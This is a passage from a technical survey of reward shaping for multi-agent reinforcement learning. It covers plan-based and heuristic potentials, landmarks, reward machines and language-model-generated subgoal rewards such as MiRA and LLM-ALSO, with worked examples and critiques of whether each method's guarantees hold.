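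This average is easy to compute for six kitchen actions but not for a steering angle, which can take any value in a range. Sampling random angles doesn't solve the problem, because the critic may have had little training on them. Huang instead takes the default from the actions the agent has tried. In simulated driving tasks with two to seven controlled vehicles, this worked better than COMA, VDN and QMIX.

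Teams of language models pose a similar problem, because no program can list every message an agent might have written. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replace one message, let the rest of the team continue, and compare the final rewards to estimate whether the original message was better than the alternatives. The estimate is unbiased if the record contains everything that affects the later agents. With four continuations per message, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.69 with a more thorough reference, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same runs. Chen and colleagues also show why removing an agent measures something different, namely the value of having the agent at all.

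Rewarding only the agent whose work the team uses can also train agents to be selected, even when this only takes reward away from other agents. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove this in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* for a team where several agents answer a question and a router selects one answer. Suppose two agents are both correct, each correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the router selects the first agent 80% of the time. If only the selected agent is rewarded, the first agent earns 0.8 on average, but its contribution is 0 because the other agent's answer is also correct.

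Ben-Gal and Tong also prove that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected direction of learning unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the agent's own output. A contribution signal of this kind can therefore improve on shared reward only by reducing noise, which suggests that it should help larger teams more. In training on school mathematics problems, contribution signals did no better than shared reward with three agents, but with nine they did better in 24 of 30 comparisons. At twice the best learning rate for shared reward, 4 of 10 agents trained on shared reward collapsed, compared with none trained on contributions.

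Rewarding only the selected agent did almost as well in the nine-agent test. The router in that test selected agents at random, so agents couldn't increase their chances of being selected, and the rule's bias disappeared.

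## Deriving subgoal values from plans and task descriptions

A large task has too many states for designers to choose a sensible potential for each one by hand. But they often know which actions exist, what each action requires and what it changes. A program can use a description of these actions to find subgoals and estimate how far each subgoal is from the goal.

### From a plan to a potential

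STRIPS is a common notation for such descriptions. It represents a state as a list of facts, and an action by its preconditions (facts that must be true beforehand) and its effects (facts it makes true or false). In the parts task, the precondition of mounting is that the part is on the counter, and the effects are that the part is mounted and no longer on the counter. Given the actions, the starting facts and the goal, a planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

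Grześ and Kudenko, in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, turned such a plan into a potential. A program works out which facts hold after each step of the plan, and a state that matches step k receives the potential

Φ(s) = ω × k

where ω is a scale factor. The plan for the parts task is to place, mount and deliver. With ω = 10, the potential is 0, 10 and 20 in the three states before delivery, and 0 afterwards. Placing then earns 0.9 × 10 = 9, mounting earns 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8, and delivering earns 20 − 20 = 0. The return is 9 + 0.9 × 8 = 16.2, as it was without shaping.

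A step in a plan is usually much coarser than an agent's action. "Move to room B" may take a dozen moves on a grid, which the agent still has to learn. The agent may also enter states outside the plan. If those states all had a potential of 0, the agent would be penalized for entering them, and if its next planned step was impossible, it might never leave the plan. Grześ and Kudenko therefore give each such state the potential of the last plan state the agent visited. This makes the potential depend on history, which the results on changing potentials allow.

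The method was tested on a single agent whose task was to collect six flags in a maze before leaving. In ten runs without shaping, a SARSA agent never learned to collect more than one flag. It picked up a flag near the exit and left. With the plan-based potential, it learned to collect all six in some runs.

Grześ and Kudenko also computed a potential value for every combination of room and collected flags, so that the potential rose along many routes instead of one. The agent that used this potential did worse than the agent with the plan. In the first 50 episodes of one run, it visited 202 combinations, compared with 106 for the other agent. It divided its practice among so many long routes that the short route with few flags looked best before it had learned any of the long ones.

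### Two agents and six flags

Devlin and Kudenko extended the method to two agents. Each agent stops when it reaches the exit. Once both have arrived, each receives 100 for every flag the team has collected, up to 600. The agents receive no other task reward, and a discount factor of 0.99 gives them an incentive to finish quickly.

The study compared joint plans, which divide the flags between the agents, with individual plans. Each agent makes its individual plan as if it were alone, so both intend to collect every flag.

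| | Flags for agent 1, in order | Flags for agent 2, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Joint plan | A, B | F, E, C, D |
| Individual plans | C, E, F, B, A, D | F, E, C, B, A, D |

Devlin and Kudenko chose ω so that the highest potential equalled the highest possible reward. Agent 1's joint plan has nine steps, counting moves between rooms as well as flags, so ω = 600/9, or about 66.7. Picking up flag A takes the agent from step 1 to step 2 and earns 0.99 × 133.3 − 66.7 = 65.3. Any move that doesn't advance the plan subtracts 1% of the current potential, which is 6 at the last step, and reaching the exit subtracts all 600.

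They ran each design 30 times and compared shaping based on the plans with no shaping and with a potential of 100 for each flag an agent had collected itself. All the shaped teams did better than the unshaped team. Teams with the joint plan did significantly better than those with individual plans or the flag count alone, and consistently collected all six flags.

With individual plans, agent 1 typically abandoned its plan and went straight to the exit, while agent 2 collected all six flags. Both agents still received 600, but later than with the joint plan, so the reward was worth less. Agent 1 lost nothing by leaving the flags to agent 2, because each agent received the full team reward regardless of which one collected the flags. Occasionally agent 1 picked up flag D, or more rarely D and A. These flags come last in agent 2's plan, so taking them shortened agent 2's route without disrupting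 its early steps.

Devlin and Kudenko tried several remedies, including making the agents compete for reward. This brought agent 1 back into the task, but both agents then left after collecting two or three flags because the next one might already be gone. Even teams with the joint plan no longer collected every flag.

Starting all value estimates at 600 worked better. Every action then looked promising until an agent tried it, so the agents explored more and sometimes learned to share the flags well. The improvement for teams with individual plans was uncertain (p = 0.064), and learning took longer. With twelve flags it took so long that Devlin and Kudenko completed only one run.

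Reducing the overlap between the plans also helped the teams learn faster. When each agent planned to collect only four flags, the plans shared two flags instead of six. But someone has to know which flags to remove from which plan, and individual planning was meant to avoid that coordination.

In a larger version with twelve flags and three agents, individual plans did about as well as they had with two agents. The third agent started in the middle, which left fewer flags in dispute, so adding agents doesn't necessarily increase conflict.

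In the parts task, neither robot can deliver a part alone, so a planner that ignores the other robot would find no plan, and the method would fail before training began. Individual planning suits tasks that each agent could finish by itself, given enough time.

### When the plan is wrong

The quality of a plan is limited by the description it comes from. Grześ and Kudenko tested four kinds of error using SARSA and DynaQ. DynaQ also learns a model of the environment and trains on simulated steps.

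| Error in the plan | Result |
|---|---|
| Misses a direct connection between two rooms | Little harm; the agent could discover the shortcut |
| Assumes a connection that doesn't exist | SARSA failed; DynaQ came close to the best solution |
| Leaves out a flag | Only DynaQ improved on the plan |
| Collects the flags in an inefficient order | Only DynaQ improved on the plan, and only with an extra potential for each flag |

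The missed shortcut did little harm because using it took the agent from step 6 directly to step 9, which earned a larger shaping reward. In the other cases, shaping did not change the optimal policy, but SARSA did not find it.

In *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko let an agent correct its own plan. Their agent received plans with flags that didn't exist. For each flag, it kept a confidence score, the number of times it had found the flag divided by the number of times it had failed to. If the score fell below 0.3, the agent searched the room where the flag should have been, trying every available action from every square. If it still didn't find the flag, it deleted the flag from the description and made a new plan.

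With one, two or three false flags, this agent matched an agent with a correct plan after a few hundred episodes. An agent that couldn't revise its plan did worse throughout the 50,000 episodes. The search could remove false flags but not add missing ones, and it relied on a simulator that could return to earlier states.

Efthymiadis and colleagues also assumed that nothing changes unless the agent changes it, which is not true in a team. To the agent, a flag that a partner always takes first looks just like a flag that doesn't exist. If only one agent deleted the flag from its plan, that would resolve the conflict, but if both did, neither plan would include it.

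*Learning from Less* (2025) uses a planner that can weigh uncertain outcomes. After exploring, it selects the plan with the highest estimated chance of success. The agent receives extra reward only for following the plan's steps in order, so it can't collect rewards for later steps before doing the earlier ones. If the plan contains a detour, however, the agent also receives extra reward for taking it.

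### Estimated distance to the goal

A plan covers one route, but an agent may need guidance wherever it is. Planners have long used heuristics, which quickly estimate the remaining cost from any state. A common heuristic ignores every action effect that makes a fact false. In the flag task, a robot that has moved from hall A to room B still counts as being in hall A, so the estimate leaves out return trips. This simplified problem is much easier to solve, and the length of its solution serves as the estimate h(s).

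Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning*, used such estimates as potentials. Their task reward is −1 for every step until the goal. The obvious potential is −h(s), but h counts all steps equally, while the agent discounts later ones. They therefore used −h_γ(s), where

h_γ = (1 − γʰ) / (1 − γ)

In the parts task, the true distances to delivery are 3, 2 and 1 steps, and with γ = 0.9 the discounted distances are 2.71, 1.9 and 1. If each step had a task reward of −1 and delivery earned nothing extra, placing would earn −1 − 0.9 × 1.9 + 2.71 = 0 in total. Mounting and delivering would also earn 0, and waiting in state 0 would earn −0.73. With −h as the potential, placing would earn 0.2, so the learner would have to correct its estimates even though the distances were exact. The discounted version also keeps the potential finite at dead ends, where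 a heuristic may give an infinite distance, because h_γ can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

Gehring and colleagues trained neural networks on small problems and used the learned values to guide a search on larger ones. The table shows how many test problems the search solved while evaluating at most 100,000 states. The heuristic in this comparison adds up the estimated cost of each goal fact. The results with learning are averages over 20 training runs.

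| Type of problem (number tested) | Learning without shaping | Heuristic without learning | Learning with the heuristic as potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks (250) | 73 | 126 | 187 |
| Ferry (250) | 40 | 138 | 234 |
| Parking (700) | 1 | 607 | 619 |
| Logistics (250) | 0 | 106 | 54 |

Shaping helped learning in all four domains, but in logistics the search did better with the original heuristic than with the learned values. A second heuristic solved 243 logistics problems by itself and only 80 after learning. Yet during training on small problems, shaping had increased how often the logistics agents reached the goal, from 93 times to about 500. The values they learned evidently did not work on large problems.

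The designer has to supply a complete list of actions with predictable effects. Another weakness for teams is that the estimate counts actions instead of time steps. If two robots can split ten actions equally and work simultaneously, they need five steps, but the estimate is ten.

### Landmarks

A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every valid plan. Maliah, Shani and Stern, in ICAPS's *Proceedings of the 4th Workshop on Distributed and Multi-Agent Planning* (2016), describe how a program finds landmarks by working backwards from the goal. It finds every action that could make a known landmark true. If these actions all share a precondition, that precondition is also a landmark. If they don't, the program can combine some of their preconditions into an "either–or" landmark.

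In the parts task, delivery requires a mounted part, and mounting requires a part on the counter. The three landmarks are therefore a part on the counter, a mounted part and a delivered part. A state's score is the number of landmarks the robots still have to reach, which is 3 in state 0, 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The program has to record which landmarks the robots have reached, since a mounted part is no longer on the counter. It also has to count the first landmark again if the supplier takes the part back.

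Suppose the supplier can also hand the part straight to the assembler. The counter is then no longer a landmark, so the score doesn't favor the slower route. The program instead finds the landmark "on the counter or in the supplier's hands", but this is already true at the start. States 0 and 1 now both have a score of 2, so the count is the same whether the supplier places the part or waits.

Landmarks are also useful when agents want to keep parts of their models private. In one of the paper's examples, caterers unload food at logistics centres and army trucks take it to bases whose locations the army wants to hide. The agents search for landmarks together. When a landmark includes private facts, the other agents see only an identification number, and each agent records which of its own facts belong to that number. To score a state, the program combines the agents' reports of which landmarks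 are satisfied.

A planner using this count solved 184 competition problems from 12 domains, compared with 161 for one using a distance heuristic. The planner using the count solved more woodworking problems (18 against 5) but fewer block-stacking problems (12 against 18). A planner that combined both heuristics with techniques for computing them less often solved 213. Maliah and colleagues used the scores to guide a search and didn't test them as rewards. A designer could turn the count into a potential by multiplying it by a negative number.

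### Reward machines

A plan is a single list of steps, but a task may allow several routes or send the agents back to an earlier stage. A reward machine can represent both. It is an automaton whose states are the stages of the task. Events such as "part placed" move it from one stage to the next, and some of these transitions earn a reward. The machine for the parts task has four stages: start, placed, mounted and delivered. The event "taken back" returns it from placed to start.

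The designer must define the events and write a function that detects them in the environment. *Decentralized Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Reward Machines* (2021) adds the machine's stage to the state, which serves the same purpose as the flags for one-time bonuses. The designer can also assign a potential to each stage, as with the steps of a plan.

*Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2020) splits a team's reward machine into one per agent. In its example, agent 1 presses a yellow button so that agent 2 can reach a green one. The green button lets agent 3 join agent 2 at a red button, which they must press together. Agent 1 can then walk to the goal. The designer lists the events each agent needs to know about, and a program merges the stages that the agent can't tell apart. Agent 1's task becomes pressing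 the yellow button, waiting for the red one to be pressed, and going to the goal.

Some splits change the task, so Neary and colleagues recombine the agents' machines and check whether the result allows the same sequences of events as the original. In the parts task, suppose the supplier's list contains "placed", "taken back" and "mounted", and the assembler's contains "mounted" and "delivered". This split passes because both machines must register "mounted" at the same time, and the supplier's machine can do so only after "placed". If "mounted" is missing from the supplier's list, the split fails because the combined machine would accept mounting a part that nobody has placed. The designer can then add events to the lists and test again.

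If the split passes, the team completes its task exactly when every agent's machine reaches its final stage. Without discounting, this gives limits on the team's chance of success:

(sum of the agents' chances) − (n − 1) ≤ team's chance ≤ lowest agent's chance

For ten agents that each succeed 95% of the time, the team's chance is somewhere between 50% and 95%.

Neary and colleagues trained each agent separately and simulated its partners' events at random times. In a task where ten agents had to meet before going to separate goals, agents trained this way quickly learned to succeed, while methods that trained the agents together did not succeed within the allowed time. In a two-agent version, an ordinary hierarchical method did slightly better than separate training. Separate training assumes that partners will eventually do their part and that agents affect each other only through the listed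 events. The second assumption fails when, for example, chefs block each other's way in a narrow kitchen.

The test can also reject a split that would work in practice. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) relaxes the test by adding knowledge about which events can follow which. If the designer adds the rule that robots can mount or take back a part only when it is on the counter, the rejected split of the parts task passes. The supplier no longer needs to know about mounting, because the environment enforces the order.

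*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) removes the need to choose event lists. Its program creates a three-stage automaton for each event in the team's machine, which records whether the event may be needed later, is possible now, or is no longer needed. If an event occurs twice in a task, each occurrence has its own automaton, so different agents can handle them.

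The program then assigns events to agents according to their measured success and sets a required success rate for each event. These rates have to be high, because a team that must complete five events in a row needs a success rate of about 99% on each to reach 95% overall. In a maze where a chess king, knight and rook had to press plates to open gates, the king completed one of its events only 1% of the time. The program switched the team to another route and reassigned events until every measured rate on that route was at least 98%.

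On each of three other tasks, all five trained teams succeeded in every final test. In timing trials, the comparison methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. However, the agents work on only one event at a time, which made some episodes longer. Waiting agents must also not get in the way.

*Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* starts with a separate automaton for each agent and lets the tasks change between episodes. An agent's potential is 0 until its automaton is complete and 1 afterward. The agents still need the shared task reward, because an agent rewarded only for its own task would gain nothing by standing on a button to hold a door open for its partner.

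### Lists of subgoals from people

People who can't write a formal description can often name the important steps. In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) asked ten people to mark two subgoals on maps of two navigation tasks. Five others described in writing how a robot arm should pick up a box and move it. All five gave the same two subgoals, reaching the box and then grasping it.

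The potential was a scale factor η times the number of subgoals reached in order. For comparison, Okudo and Yamada tested random subgoals and a simpler potential that was η at a subgoal and 0 everywhere else. The table shows the average training time until agents could cross a four-room map in 50 steps and until the arm succeeded 60% of the time.

| Potential | Four rooms (episodes) | Robot arm (training rounds) |
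|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 110 |
| Rises with each of people's subgoals | 36 | 75 |
| Rises with each random subgoal | 38 | 175 |
| Positive only at people's subgoals | 376 | 189 |

The simpler potential failed because the agent lost η as soon as it left a subgoal. In the four-room task, it lost only 1% of η per step by staying, so staying looked better at first.

Random subgoals worked almost as well as people's in the four-room map, where about 65% of the random ones happened to lie on a shortest route, while none did in the robot arm task. People's subgoals did not perform statistically significantly better than no shaping in either of these tasks, but they did in the other navigation task, steering a ball around obstacles.

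In both navigation tasks, the best scale η was one hundredth of the reward for reaching the goal, and an η equal to the whole reward made learning worse in the four-room map. Devlin and Kudenko had let the potential rise to the full reward, so a scale that works in one task may not suit another. Okudo and Yamada tested only single agents. For a team, people would also have to say which agent should reach each subgoal, or the agents could conflict over subgoals, like agents with individual plans.

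## Learning subgoal values and writing them with language models

People can quickly name the steps of one robot-arm task, but an agent working on websites may face a thousand tasks with different steps. A language model can write a list of subgoals for each task. A second model can then learn from the agent's runs how much progress each state represents, so nobody has to choose the potential by hand.

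### MiRA, step by step

*A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) presents MiRA, a Google DeepMind method that trains a single language model agent to use websites. The task reward is 1 if a language model judge decides that the agent has completed the task, and 0 otherwise.

Gemini 2.5 Pro first reads the task and a screenshot of the starting page and writes a fixed number of subgoals, normally four. If the task is to ask a sports forum for running shoes under $100, the subgoals are to open the forum, start a post, write it and submit it. After the agent tries the task, Gemini 2.5 Pro also marks which subgoals the agent had completed at each step.

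MiRA turns these marks into a progress label that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. In a successful run that completes three subgoals at steps 2, 4 and 6 and ends at step 9, the label is 1/3 at step 2 and 2/3 at step 4, so step 3 gets 1/2. MiRA spreads the last third of the increase from step 4 to the end of the run, because the agent may still have to check its work and give an answer after the last subgoal. Step 7 therefore gets 0.87 and step 9 gets 1.

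A critic, a language model with one added output between 0 and 1, learns to predict the label from the task, the agent's past actions and the current page. It learns only from successful runs. For the critic's first round of training, Wang and colleagues also removed runs of 15 steps or more and runs that repeated an action more than five times. This filter matters because the label rises at every step of a run, even if the step achieved nothing.

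The agent then trains on the reward

r + α [P(next state) − P(state)]

where r is the task reward, P is the predicted progress and α is a weight, set to 0.3. A step that raises progress from 1/3 to 1/2 earns 0.05. Training runs in six phases, and after each one the program selects new practice tasks that resemble the agent's failures.

### Whether the subgoals predict success

The share of subgoals that a run completed separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.84, so a random successful run had a higher share than a random failed run about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. The subgoals did less well as an all-or-nothing test, with an F1 score of 0.68. Of the runs that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded, but only 60% of the successful runs had completed every subgoal. The other successful runs had found a different route or missed something that only the checker required.

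Wang and colleagues measured this on runs of an agent they had already trained with MiRA, so it had practised completing such subgoals. With the same subgoals and checker, the AUROC was 0.79 for runs by Llama 3.1 8B and 0.91 for runs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using six subgoals instead of four raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.87, but only 56% of successful runs completed all six.

### Results on WebArena-Lite

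WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on five kinds of website, including a forum, a shop and a map. The fairest comparison is with WebRL, an earlier method that learns only from the final outcome. Both methods started from the same trained version of Gemma 3 12B, which solved 30.9% of the tasks, and trained it further in six phases. WebRL reached 35.1% and MiRA 43.0%, a difference of 13 tasks. Without the progress critic, MiRA levelled off at about 35%, so the subgoal reward probably accounts for most of the gain.

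The gain was largest on GitLab and shop administration tasks, which have strict procedures, and absent on map tasks. On the full WebArena set of 812 tasks, MiRA solved 30.4% and WebRL 24.0%. With Llama 3.1 8B, MiRA scored 41.2% on the smaller set and WebRL 38.8%, each with a standard error of more than one point, so that difference could be due to chance.

MiRA also beat GPT-4o (13.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (23.0%), but Wang and colleagues did not train those two models on the benchmark's websites. The two models also date from 2024 and 2025, so we can infer little about current models from the comparison.

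Training also reduced how often the agent got stuck in a loop, from 33% of cases to about 21%, but it stopped with a wrong answer more often, in about 31%. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase partly to the judge, which often approves a run for reaching the right page without checking the answer.

### Why a large weight does harm

In a separate set of runs, Wang and colleagues varied the weight of the progress reward.

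| Weight α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved (%) | 30.9 | 31.5 | 36.4 | 28.5 | 25.5 |

These figures are not comparable with the 43.0%, which came from all six phases. Wang and colleagues describe the tasks as a held-out validation set, but all five percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 165, the size of the whole benchmark. If they chose the weight using the test tasks, the main result is somewhat inflated.

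A large weight α can mislead the agent. Suppose one approach always completes three of the four subgoals but never the task, while another completes the task one time in five and otherwise makes no progress. Ignoring discounting, the first earns 0.75α and the second 0.2(1 + α). With α = 0.3, the second approach earns more, 0.26 against 0.225. With α = 0.8, the first earns more, 0.6 against 0.36, even though it never completes the task.

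A correct potential could not cause this reversal, because it would drop to zero when the episode failed and cancel the accumulated reward. MiRA's progress score keeps its value when the episode ends. MiRA also omits the discount factor, 0.9 in training, when it subtracts the current state's progress score from the next state's. This adds 0.1α times the next state's progress score to every step's reward, even when the agent only waits.

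MiRA also departs from ordinary shaping by judging actions with a second critic, which estimates the chance of final success and is trained without the progress reward. In ordinary shaping, the learned value of a state falls by Φ(s), which cancels the reward for reaching it. Here the value doesn't fall, so the reward isn't cancelled. Suppose the parts task with the shortcut has a poor potential of 20 for the part on the counter, 10 for the mounted part and 0 elsewhere. Even with the discount factor in the shaping reward, a one-step estimate with unshaped values gives 18 + 0.9 × 18 = 34.2 for using the counter and 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 27 for the direct handover. The true values are 16.2 and 18, so the estimate wrongly favours the counter. MiRA reduces this error, but does not remove it, by mixing such one-step estimates with the rewards the agent collected over the rest of the run.

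Wang and colleagues say that the invariance theorem does not apply to MiRA, because of the missing discount factor and the separate critic. In their March 2026 version, *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026), they used the same reward but argued that subgoal potentials "do not modify the final optimization target", because the success critic learns only from the task reward. That is true of the critic, but the agent learns from both rewards. The March version was also inconsistent, since elsewhere they described MiRA as a practical method outside the classical theory.

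That version also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro subgoals without any shaping, as a checklist to consult while working. Its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%. A checklist can still mislead an agent, but it adds no reward that the agent could collect instead of finishing the task.

### Confining a language model's scores to a potential

A designer who wants the guarantee can let the language model choose only the potential. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, do this for an agent that works through a list of subgoals one at a time. A language model scores how close state s is to the current subgoal g, and a multiple of the score serves as the potential Φ(s, g). The agent receives

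F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

Hounwanou and colleagues argue that the optimal policies stay the same however wrong the scores are, and whatever rule decides when the subgoal changes.

The argument works as long as the subgoal stays the same. Suppose it changes from g to g′ after step t, counting from 0. The agent has just received γΦ(s′, g), but the next step subtracts Φ(s′, g′). The two terms don't cancel, and the return keeps a remainder of

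γᵗ⁺¹ [Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s′, g′)]

In the parts task, let the subgoals be "part on the counter", "part mounted" and "product delivered". The potential is 10 when the current subgoal is complete and 0 otherwise, and it is 0 after delivery. Placing the part earns 9. The subgoal then changes, so nothing deducts the 10, and mounting earns another 9. The counter route is worth 9 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.81 × 20 = 33.3. The direct handover never puts the part on the counter, so it earns no shaping reward and is worth 18. This makes the slower counter route optimal, as would an event bonus of 9 for each subgoal.

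Looping can also return, because the algorithm queries the language model for a new list of subgoals at regular intervals and when the agent takes too long on one. If the supplier takes the part back and waits, the new list may well start with placing it, which would earn the supplier 9 again.

The terms cancel if the potential at the end of each step uses the new subgoal, as in γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g). But with these scores, placing the part would earn nothing. To keep the guidance, the designer can add 10 to the potential for every finished subgoal, making the potentials 0, 10 and 20 along the counter route. That route is then worth 16.2 again, and the shortcut is worth 18.

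Hounwanou and colleagues checked their claim numerically in a task with three states, but without changing subgoals. They also left a potential at the end of the episode. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the best policy has a value of 0.9 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71, where the 0.81 comes from the final state. The four potentials they tried were too mild in the final state to change the best policy. With a potential of −10 in the final state and 0 elsewhere, finishing would earn −7.2 and waiting forever would earn −1, so the agent should wait.

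The quality of the subgoal list therefore matters more than the claimed guarantee suggests. On 20 grid-world tasks, Qwen 2.5 14B produced plans that covered 54.8% of the subgoals in hand-written plans and added 5.3 others on average. The program matched subgoals by shared words, so it may have missed some good ones that were worded differently. But each irrelevant subgoal the agent completes can leave a remainder in its return.

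### Letting training results choose the potential

Even a correct potential may slow learning, and designers can't determine from a proof which one will help. In *LLM-ALSO*, Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026) test proposals from language models by training teams with them. Their experiments use Level-Based Foraging, a grid game in which agents collect food together.

The potential is a weighted sum of six measures:

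Φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₆φ₆

These cover food collected, movement towards food, exploration, readiness to lift food together, the division of targets among agents, and stable behaviour late in training. One language model diagnoses what the team is doing wrong, such as all crowding around the same food. A second proposes weights and an overall strength for the shaping reward. Neither model can add a reward outside this formula.

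In most experiments, the program first trains six candidates for 850,000 steps each and keeps the best. After 1 million and again after 1.5 million steps, it makes seven copies of the team and trains them for another 300,000 steps. One copy keeps the old potential, and the others try new ones in two rounds of three. The program then uses a fixed rule to compare their task rewards and accepts a new potential only if it clearly beats the old one. In one run, it accepted a new potential at the first checkpoint and rejected all six at the second.

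The baselines were training without shaping, a fixed hand-designed potential, and a potential that a single language model proposed before the main run. The table gives the average task reward over training for the harder settings, on a scale from 0 to 1. QMIX and MAPPO are the learning methods.

| Setting | No shaping | Fixed potential | Single model | LLM-ALSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, 2 agents, 10 × 10 grid | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
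| QMIX, 3 agents, 15 × 15 grid | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| MAPPO, 3 agents, 15 × 15 grid | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

LLM-ALSO had the highest average in nine of ten settings, though some margins were tiny. It also used much more training, because its 14 trial copies ran for 4.2 million steps in total, about twice as many as the main run. Wu and colleagues do not include these steps in the main run's 2.05 million.

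Selection may explain part of the gain. When a copy wins, the main run continues with its trained agents as well as its potential, so it also keeps any improvement those agents made by chance. A fairer control would train seven copies with the same potential and continue with the best.

Wu and colleagues do not assume that their shaping preserves the optimal policies, because the potential uses records of past events, such as failed attempts to lift food. This is more cautious than necessary, since a potential that depends on history still preserves the optimal policies if it is zero at the end of the episode. This holds for each set of weights, so changing the weights between stages does not change the optimal policies.

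### Learning a reward from rankings

ARMS, Abboud and Gal's method, learns a reward for each action from the task reward alone, without a language model or a list of subgoals. It stores 16-step segments of experience and compares them in pairs. If an agent earned more task reward in one segment than in the other, ARMS trains a neural network to give that segment a higher total reward too. The agents train on the network's rewards for a while, and then the network trains on their new experience.

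The advantage grew as the task reward became rarer. With 16 agents, teams collected the following task reward on average.

| Steps between rewards | No shaping | Distance-based potential | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 20 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 30 | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |

When agents received the task reward immediately, ARMS had no advantage. When rewards arrive every 30 steps, a random 16-step piece has about a 53% chance of containing one, and in 22% of pairs neither piece does. The method still learned something useful because the program compares thousands of pairs.

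These are the same low-exploration runs in which agents collected reward by stepping back and forth and hardly ever reached a destination. They show that ARMS is good at increasing the task reward it receives, but not that the agents travelled well. With more exploration, teams of 32 had about 4.3 collisions per time step on new maps with ARMS, compared with 6.6 with the potential and 7.8 without shaping. Abboud and Gal report the number of destinations reached only for ARMS, so it is unclear whether fewer collisions meant more arrivals.

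Their equilibrium proof rightly excludes chance events, because a network could learn to rank outcomes perfectly and still teach the wrong choice when chance is involved. For example, if three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 9 and 20, an even chance of 0 or 20 averages 10, which is better than a certain 9. Learned rewards of 0, 5 and 6 keep the same order, but the gamble now averages 3, which is worse than a certain 5.

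### Turning comparisons between agents into potentials

A team's progress doesn't reveal who caused it. *MARS-RA* asks a model that can read images which of two robots is contributing more. During training, Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the camera images of each pair of active robots, once in each order, because the order can influence its answer. The program then finds scores c that best fit the answers under the Bradley–Terry model:

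P(i preferred to j) = exp(cᵢ) / (exp(cᵢ) + exp(cⱼ))

It rescales the scores so that they add up to 1, and each robot's share becomes its potential.

In the parts task, suppose both robots start with a share of 0.5. After the supplier places the part, the supplier's share is 0.75 and the assembler's is 0.25. After the assembler mounts it, the shares are reversed. The supplier receives 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.175 for placing the part, but 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.525 when the assembler mounts it, even though the team needs the part mounted. Over the whole episode, the supplier's shaping rewards add up to −0.5, whatever policy it follows.

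Because the shares always add up to 1, the team's total shaping reward before the last step is −0.1 per step, whatever the robots do. The potentials can show whether a robot is doing more than its partner, but not whether the team is making progress. A learner that adds up the robots' rewards would get no guidance from the potentials.

The tests used simulated robots that drop out when their batteries run down and return later. The final success rates were 52% for two robots passing through a doorway, 68% for three robots herding sheep and 46% for four robots collecting balls. All the baselines stayed below 50% on every task. In one baseline, the model scored each robot directly, and the results fluctuated more and were worse overall. In Overcooked, direct scores worked about as well as comparisons. After training in a simulated copy of a real room, two physical robots passed through the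 doorway without colliding in 16 of 25 attempts.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 agreed with the simulator's detailed reward on more than 70% of comparisons. Most errors occurred when all the robots faced a wall. Better models and repeated questions both raised the success rate, but they correct different errors. *MARS-RA* proves that more comparisons bring the scores closer to the model's own preferences, so if the model consistently undervalues a robot that holds a door open, repeating the question will not correct the error. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from 12 per time step with four active robots to 90 with ten.

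### Proofs and measurements compared

| Method | What a proof covers | Where the trained system may differ | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiRA | Nothing about the reward it uses | Not applicable | Tasks solved, against a matched method |
| Hounwanou and colleagues | Optimal policies, while the subgoal stays the same and the final potential is zero | Subgoals change during an episode | Mainly the quality of plans |
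| LLM-ALSO | No guarantee claimed | Not applicable | Task reward, without counting trial runs |
| ARMS | Equilibria, if the learned ranking is exact and nothing happens by chance | A network estimates the ranking from samples | Task reward and collisions |
| MARS-RA | Equilibria, if each share is the same on arriving in a state and on leaving it | The shares may not reflect true contributions | Success rates in simulation and with two real robots |

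A proof that shaping preserves equilibria does not show that it raises the success rate. *MARS-RA* can preserve every equilibrium even if the model's comparisons are worthless, but such comparisons lower its success rate. MiRA has no such guarantee, yet it provides the clearest evidence that subgoal rewards helped, because removing them eliminated most of its advantage.

### Rewards for each turn in teams of language models

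MiRA's checker could also mark the progress of a team of language models that take turns. The designer would then have to decide which agents receive the reward for each turn. Rewarding only the agent that acted breaks the equilibrium guarantee, which requires each agent to receive every change in its own potential, including changes that its partners cause.

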